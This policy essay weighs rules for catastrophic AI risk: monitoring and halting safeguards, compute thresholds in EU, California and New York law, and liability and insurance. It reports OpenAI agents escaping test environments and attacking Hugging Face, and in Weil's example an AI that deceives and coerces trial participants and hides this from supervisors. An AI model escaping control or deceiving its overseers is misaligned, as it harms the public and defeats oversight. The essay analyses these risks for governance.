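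The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. In July, the agents had been active in Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own models. A developer's halt system also cannot reach a stolen copy of a model or an open-weight model on someone else's computer. It protects best against misbehaviour that the developer can detect while the model still runs on the developer's machines.

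Monitoring is the only safeguard here whose use of computing power has been measured. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Monitoring would therefore add about $200 million for every $1 billion a company spends on running those models. To justify that $200 million, monitoring would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills every American by about 6 in 100 million. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers. It hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

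Safeguards also take time. OpenAI says its response to the July incident caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety. Part of that delay came from adding protection late. A company that builds isolation and monitoring before training might lose less time, although no one has measured how much.

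OpenAI wants to go further and require a written safety argument before any frontier training run continues. The argument would be modeled on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making it as rigorous for AI will be difficult. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do, but it applies to one training run rather than to AI as a whole. It also gives reviewers specific claims to check, such as whether the monitors cover every test.

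### Emergency plans

Emergency plans are for when the other safeguards have failed. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that developers and governments had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend agreed definitions, escalation rules, regular exercises and containment measures that people can use quickly. They also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

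OpenAI's experience a year later supports the recommendation about escalation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI now has clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is a sensible default because a needless pause usually does much less harm than a missed emergency.

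Governments can also rehearse their response to an AI security incident, as American officials and companies did in two 2024 exercises described by Egan and colleagues. The exercises led to a guide on sharing information. Egan and colleagues also want a permanent board to investigate AI incidents, with the power to demand evidence. An earlier American cybersecurity board relied on voluntary cooperation and part-time members, and completed only three major investigations.

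METR thinks tracing an AI agent's misbehaviour to its causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests starting with a narrower inquiry, which could establish the basic facts sooner. Its report on Hugging Face took six days of fieldwork and about $400,000 of free computing credits, a small sum compared with the cost of repeating the mistake.

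### Do targeted safeguards always pass a cost test?

An inexpensive safeguard doesn't necessarily pass. A classifier that blocked many biologists but was easy for attackers to evade would not be worth using, even if it cost the developer almost nothing to run.

A safeguard can also pass a cost test easily and still leave most of the danger in place. Suppose there is a 1 percent risk that AI causes a catastrophe that kills every American, and a tenth of that risk comes from engineered pandemics. A safeguard that prevents half of those pandemics lowers the total risk to 0.95 percent. That reduction is worth $1.7 trillion, so the safeguard would be worth adopting at almost any realistic price, but 95 percent of the original risk would remain.

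Some safeguards also require developers to know the danger in advance. Developers can't filter out dangerous material, or write a classifier for dangerous requests, until they have decided what counts as dangerous. That is feasible for pathogens and cyberattacks, but much harder for loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs would be. OpenAI knew in July that its models might be good at hacking, since it was testing them for that, but it had not prepared for hundreds of supposedly separate agents to work together.

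Isolating a model and being able to halt it depend less on foreseeing specific dangers. A model without internet access can't easily attack a hospital or a bank, even if no one anticipated the attack. Officials who expect surprises should therefore give these general safeguards more weight than a long list of forbidden topics. The safeguards are still targeted, because they apply to the training and testing of the most capable models and don't restrict ordinary users.

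The limited coverage of these safeguards is a bigger problem than their cost, because OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and its own safeguards won't protect anyone from those models. It has asked governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. Such a requirement could also have closed some of the gaps that opened in July if it had covered internal tests as well as released products.

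As a group, targeted safeguards do well on the five tests. They reduce some catastrophic risks, although the best evidence concerns hacking and comes largely from the developers. Less burdensome measures that protect as well are hard to find, and society loses mainly computing power, some research time and the value of wrongly refused requests. Few safeguards could cause a catastrophe themselves, though testing a model's most dangerous abilities without strong isolation might cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Developers can reverse almost all of them by relaxing a filter or reducing monitoring. For open-weight models, the safeguards have to work before release because developers can't take back published weights.

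## Can a computing-power threshold confine regulation to the riskiest developers?

A government that makes safeguards compulsory has to decide which developers must adopt them. If it includes everyone who trains a model, universities and start-ups will have to pay for safeguards against a danger that now comes mostly from a few companies. The European Union, California and New York have all tried to avoid this with a compute threshold, applying their catastrophe rules mainly to models that took more than a set amount of computation to train.

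### How to count training compute

The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. For the neural networks behind chatbots, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

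Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. To pass the American threshold of 10^26 with a model of the same size, the company would need about 42 trillion tokens.

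Companies usually keep training a model after this first run, and California and New York count the later training too. If the company used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26 and both laws would cover the model.

A model's size can be a misleading guide to the computing power used to train it, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token needs 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below all of these thresholds.

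### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, but the developer has to plan the model's size and reserve chips before training starts, so compute gives regulators an early warning. Under California's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives further reasons for using a compute threshold. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The most compute-intensive models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos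 (2025), calls the method simple and clean, "albeit imprecise".

### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, in addition to providing the technical documentation and copyright policy required for every general-purpose model.

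California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to keep the ability to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's sponsor introduced a transparency bill the next year, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

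That bill became law as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sets two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades control.

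A 2026 amendment made New York's RAISE Act less strict. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is still stricter than California's law in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with a state office and share its running costs.

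| Law | Compute threshold | Who has the full duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers of any model with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
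| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |

The penalties differ much more than the thresholds. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $600 million. California's $1 million maximum is 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, so a single fine would hardly deter a company that wanted to save time. SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that passes the compute threshold has duties but faces no fine under the law for breaking them.

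### Enforcement and federal preemption

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, relying mainly on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than the state's frontier AI law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give detailed information about the incidents.

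OpenAI may not have had to report most of those incidents under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and there is evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. An official analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The compute threshold covered the right company, but the reporting duty was too narrow for the state to learn of its near misses.

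The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three attempts:

- An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for Congress to adopt.
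- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. As of late November, Congress had passed no legislation displacing the California or New York law.

Congress may yet override state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, followed it in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about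 catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. In November, however, Trahan called for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place, Broadband Breakfast reports.

The objection that state laws create a patchwork is weaker here than for AI laws in general, because California and New York use the same threshold, the same revenue test and nearly the same list of topics for the safety framework. A company can meet both states' deadlines for incident reports by sending every report within 72 hours. Illinois differs more because its law also requires third-party audits.

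### How many developers, and at what cost?

Very few companies have the full duties now. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* puts the number under the RAISE Act at a handful. The number of models above the thresholds will grow much faster than the number of companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. It warns that this growth could strain regulators and burden an increasing number of developers. But one company can train many models, so the 81 models could still come from only a dozen or two developers, and a revenue test would exclude some of them.

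Reliable estimates of compliance costs are hard to find. The American laws probably add only modest costs for companies that already publish safety frameworks. California's legislature noted that the major developers had published theirs voluntarily, and SB 53 lets developers include the report it requires in a document they already publish. The main change for these companies is that breaking their own framework becomes illegal.

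By a rough calculation, these duties have to achieve little to justify their cost. Suppose ten developers each spend $20 million a year on compliance, for a total of $200 million. At the usual value per life, the law would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills every American by about 6 in 100 million. It would also break even if it prevented one incident every five years that would have caused $1 billion in damage, the level California and New York treat as catastrophic.

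That calculation depends on the duties and hardly at all on the threshold. A legislature could keep the threshold at 10^26 and require a licence that delays every new model by three months. The law would cover the same companies, but its cost would now include whatever their models could have done in those months. A threshold can reduce the cost of an expensive duty by applying it to fewer developers, but it can't make a useless duty worthwhile.

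The light duties also give a developer a reason to promise little, because it has to follow the framework it writes. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, points out that no existing law requires safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

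The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do more to address whether safeguards are adequate. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards reach an acceptable level. The level is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

This is a cost-benefit test, and it fits the catastrophe exception badly because it requires probabilities that are missing in the hardest cases and compares the wrong quantities. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $500 billion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing every American, for an expected loss of $340 billion. The developer would pass because the benefits exceed the expected loss. Yet it could leave out a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk, a reduction worth $170 billion. Under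 a better standard, a developer would pass only if no further safeguard were worth its cost.

### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as an initial filter that regulators use to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators then need other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, before deciding which precautions it requires. Heim and Koessler also discuss alternatives to raw compute, including risk estimates, capability evaluations and different thresholds for different fields.

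A computing-power threshold can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Catching a harmless model matters little if the developer only has to run some tests and publish the results, but a dangerous model that is missed gets no further scrutiny. The milder the first duty, the lower a legislature can set the threshold. A threshold that triggered a licence requirement would have to be much more accurate.

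European law comes closest to this use of compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a developer can contest the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so regulators can correct mistakes in both directions. California and New York have no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside their frontier laws, however dangerous it is.

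A general computing-power threshold can miss dangerous specialised models. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, even though it took far less computation to train than a chatbot. An American executive order of 2023 therefore set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

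### The case against

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Three developments since then have strengthened her objection.

Training has become more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, and it would fall below the American threshold without being any safer. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Under the European guidelines, the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's total. The original RAISE Act covered some distilled models too,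 as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, but the amended text has no such clause.

Regulators could respond by counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. If training is four times as efficient as in some base year, 3 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. But somebody has to measure the improvement, and it may differ from one task to another. That makes effective compute harder to count than raw compute, and ease of counting was much of the reason for using compute.

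Models now also use a lot of computation after training. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations. This extra computation can make the answer much better, but the training total doesn't include it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators lose the ability to track which companies are attempting major advances and roughly predict the results when capability no longer depends mainly on ever larger training runs. Officials could do both because such runs needed so many chips and so much electricity.

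*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation after training could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. If a rule counted this computation, it would depend on how people use the model as well as on how its developer made it, so the same model might be exempt on one customer's computers and not on another's. A second, lower training threshold, perhaps for models trained to reason at length, would be easier to apply.

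The third difficulty is that open-weight models are only some months behind the leading companies' models. A threshold can require those companies to test and secure a new capability, but similar capabilities may soon be available for download from a company that American or European regulators can't easily reach. Fine-tuning a downloaded model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The rule can't keep the capability out of circulation for good, but it still helps during those months because governments learn what is coming and can prepare.

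A fixed threshold can also become too broad and too narrow at once. As chips get cheaper, more developers pass it with ordinary models, while better methods let dangerous models stay below it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that progress in hardware and software will erode many compute-based rules. Lawmakers could instead cover only models trained with at least, say, a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. That would keep the number of covered models steadier, but the rule could stop covering a model that can help build a weapon once someone trained a much bigger one, even though the first model would be just as dangerous as before.

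Any threshold therefore needs regular revision, and the laws differ in how easy they make it. The part of the AI Act reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for adjusting the threshold as technology changes, and the Commission can do this without a new law. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the legislature has to adopt any change. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They could exempt developers of ordinary models but could not extend the law to dangerous models as these come to need less compute.

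### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier laws cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The attack on Hugging Face supports placing duties on the whole company, because the main failures were in how OpenAI monitored its tests and responded to warnings. Duties such as securing its computers and monitoring its experiments would apply to any model the company trains, however it divides computation between training and use. Regulators would also have fewer arguments about whether a modified model counts as a new one.

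American lawmakers combine a computing-power threshold with tests of the company itself. The California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act all require a model above 10^26 operations before any duty applies. California and New York also consider the company's revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would add its spending. Under that act, a frontier developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would count as very large with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

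Company size is an imperfect measure of danger too. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $20 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and still escape the full duties in California, in New York and under the federal FRONTIER Act. It would meet the federal bill's spending condition but not its revenue condition. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework.

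It is harder to make spending tests cover developers that copy others' models, since distilling a leading model may cost a small fraction of what developing the original did. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. Companies could also split their work among several firms to stay under a threshold, which is why the American laws count affiliates together.

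Another proposal, made in an article on Lawfare, is a self-regulatory organisation that every frontier developer would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute cites a similar body for American securities firms as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry, and accepts that existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI. Critics expect such a body either to be captured by the industry or to stifle it. Capture is the more serious worry under a catastrophe exception, because the members would be judging risks that fall mostly on other people.

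### The five tests

A compute threshold doesn't reduce any risk by itself, so whether it passes the first test depends on the duties it triggers. The American duties mostly produce information, which helps only if someone acts on it, while the European ones also require developers to reduce the risks they find. On the second test, few alternatives work better than compute as a cheap first filter, provided that regulators can also cover a dangerous model below the threshold. Society loses little as long as the duties are testing, security and disclosure, but a licence that delayed every large model would need much stronger evidence to justify it. A threshold could add to the danger mainly by moving work to developers it doesn't cover, which is unlikely while compliance is cheap. Legislatures can repeal these laws or let them expire, and they should let officials lower the threshold as well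 as raise it.

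## Can liability and compulsory insurance replace rules made in advance?

Threshold laws set requirements for developers before anyone has been hurt. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which has to pay if its model causes harm. Skeptics often prefer liability because officials don't need to know which safeguards work. A developer that expects to pay for the damage from a cyberattack can choose between stronger isolation, more monitoring and a later release, and has a reason to look for the cheapest one that works.

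### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

1. Who knows more about the risk? Liability works better if companies do, and regulation if officials do.
2. Can the company pay for all the harm it might cause? If it can't, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
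3. Will anyone sue? A company that expects to escape a lawsuit also has too little reason to be careful.
4. What does each system cost to run? Courts act only after harm, while regulators have to supervise everyone all the time.

Liability has an advantage over rules made in advance because developers know far more about their models than any agency does. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no agency could write rules that would ensure its safety. But developers don't always use what they know. For example, OpenAI didn't run its monitors during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

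Whether anyone will sue depends on the kind of catastrophe. Investigators can probably trace an attack on a hospital if a company's agents launch it from the company's own computers, but they may never find out which chatbot helped terrorists make a pathogen. Weil describes an even harder case, in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that causes harm. No court would hold Meta liable for that harm, and Weil accepts that some direct regulation of open-weight models may be needed.

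The cost of running the system matters less for frontier AI than for, say, restaurant hygiene, because there are so few developers to supervise.

That leaves the ability to pay, where liability for catastrophes is weakest.

### Developers that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution is worth much less to the developer than to society.

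| Who bears the loss | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 0.5% | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer with $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Start-up with $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The larger developer would reject any precaution that cost between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, although society would gain from it. The start-up would reject one that cost $11 million.

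Lawyers call such companies judgment-proof. Once the harm exceeds a company's assets, any further harm makes no financial difference to the company. A measure that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $800 billion, but the developer would save nothing because it would be bankrupt either way.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and asks which AI companies could pay that much. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors, who could refuse, and start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't pay. These judgments are based on the companies' finances in mid-2025, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. But $20 billion is only a fiftieth of the harm in the example.

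Shavell concluded that liability and regulation generally work better together than either does alone. In a companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators misjudge how much care to require because they know too little about the risk, and companies take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can set a minimum that even a company that can't pay damages has to meet, and liability gives companies that can pay a reason to do more.

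### Charging for near misses

Weil thinks legislators and courts can change liability law so that it covers catastrophes too. The first change he proposes is strict liability. An American victim usually has to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that not building the model doesn't count as such a precaution. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the model caused the harm. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil thinks they could treat the training of unpredictable AI systems as one.

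Strict liability also encourages developers to invent better safeguards. A developer can usually avoid a finding of negligence by following established practice, so discovering a better safeguard gives it little advantage in court. Under strict liability it has to pay for every accident, so it benefits from any safeguard that prevents one.

But strict liability alone doesn't help when the developer can't pay. Weil's second change therefore adds punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the developer owes $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that using the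 system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so the developer owes another $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages for one victim = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

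N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is all the harm expected from the developer's conduct that could be paid for. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure across all the harm in CT.

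In the clinical trial, if EP and EA are equal, the formula gives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) = $20 million. If EP were 0.2 and EA were 1, the victim would get $4 million. Without this adjustment, a developer might save money by preventing the visible accidents and ignoring the underlying danger.

The example assumes that an accident happens. Weil defines CT as the harm expected in advance, but suggests that courts could in practice count the harm the system actually did. The two are equal only if the accident was certain. If the trial had a 1-in-10 chance of going wrong, the expected payable harm was $1 million, and the formula gives punitive damages of $20 billion, ten times the amount in the example. The damages are that high because the developer pays them only one time in ten. With a 1-in-1,000 chance, they come to $2 trillion, and the developer once again can't pay. Weil concedes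 that his proposal works badly if such warning accidents are rare.

Weil's proposal also works badly if the catastrophic risk is large. A developer that creates a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction would owe a millionth of the value of what would be lost. Counting only American lives, that is $3.4 billion, which a large company could pay. For a 1 percent chance, it is $34 trillion, more than a year of American GDP. A developer with $100 billion can pay in full for a risk of up to about 3 in 100,000. The risks that most worry people who invoke the catastrophe exception are larger than that, so the developer would pay less than it owes.

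### Could courts do it?

Existing law makes it hard for courts to award the damages Weil proposes. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they hesitate to set them at a high multiple of compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial. They also have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these doctrines, but that legislatures are more likely to do it. With a statute, developers would also know the new rules before the first accident.

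Even with a statute, juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil replies that every programme for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He is right that regulators can't avoid estimating the probability, but they need less precision. To require a $200 million safeguard, officials only have to be confident that its benefits exceed $200 million, whereas a jury has to settle on a single probability. In the example, the punitive damages are $200 million if the jury chooses 0.02 percent and $20 billion if it chooses 2 percent.

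In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout expects such awards to be ad hoc and to vary widely. Trout also doubts that courts can easily find small accidents closely related to the uninsurable risk. If awards are this unpredictable, a company may consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safeguards.

Large penalties for near misses also give developers a reason to hide them. If an internal accident could cost $2 billion in court, a company may prefer not to investigate it closely or write anything down. California and New York require incident reports, which could reduce this problem if lawmakers extended the requirement to more near misses. Weil's proposal therefore depends partly on the kind of advance rule it is meant to make less important.

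Skeptics may worry more about innovation. Weil answers that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits, but developers often receive only some of them. Suppose a medical model would bring society $50 billion in benefits and the developer $5 billion in profit, with $10 billion in expected harm. Society would gain a net $40 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel the project. Weil would solve this with grants, tax credits or prizes for the most beneficial kinds of AI, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. This is sensible in principle, although officials would have to estimate the benefits.

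### What would compulsory insurance add?

Insurance makes a developer pay now for damages it might owe later. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, inspect its safeguards or refuse to cover it. Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to release a model unless it could afford a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself. He admits that this is partly regulation in advance. In effect, the developer would need a licence from an insurer, so skeptics who object to government licences would have to explain why they trust insurers more.

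A policy covering the whole $1 trillion in the earlier example would solve the payment problem. A fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would save exactly what society gains. But the capital reserves of all American property and casualty insurers total only about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout. With a $20 billion policy on top of its own $100 billion, the developer would gain $0.6 billion from the precaution instead of $0.5 billion, which would hardly change its decision. The same policy would raise the start-up's gain from $10 million to $110 million. Trout likewise concludes that insurance can largely correct the problem for small companies but not for the largest ones.

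Trout still supports compulsory insurance for large developers, for other reasons. Their founders may be overconfident, competition pushes them to release models too early, and each has little incentive to pay for safety research that its rivals can copy. An insurer that covered all of them would profit from research that made any of them safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it didn't fund his research.

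Much depends on how legislators design the requirement. Trout contrasts two versions:

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named risks |
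| A company's own insurance subsidiary | Allowed | Not allowed |

He thinks the broad version would achieve almost nothing. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which have no reason to be stricter than their owners.

The narrow version would do more, but ordinary insurers might not offer the cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $200 million a year. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the developers don't.

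Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it with deductibles, inspections and conditions, such as the requirement in many cyber policies that staff use multi-factor authentication. Nobody has measured whether insurance makes frontier AI developers safer on balance.

We also don't know whether insurers can price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Trout's historical cases suggest that insurers do fairly well when they know about a danger but are unsure of its size, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly when they had not considered the danger at all, as with the September 11 attacks and the business losses during Covid lockdowns. For AI, they may at first have to base premiums on a company's size and type of business. A developer that runs more models would then pay more, but one that improved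 its safeguards wouldn't pay less.

Another way to raise more money is to make developers cover each other's damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal under which AI companies would jointly cover damages that exceed what the responsible company can pay. If one company caused $300 billion of harm and could pay only $100 billion, the others would owe the remaining $200 billion, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give companies a strong reason to watch each other. But the proposal suggests estimating riskiness from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. If the formula used only those two inputs, a careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

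### The nuclear precedent

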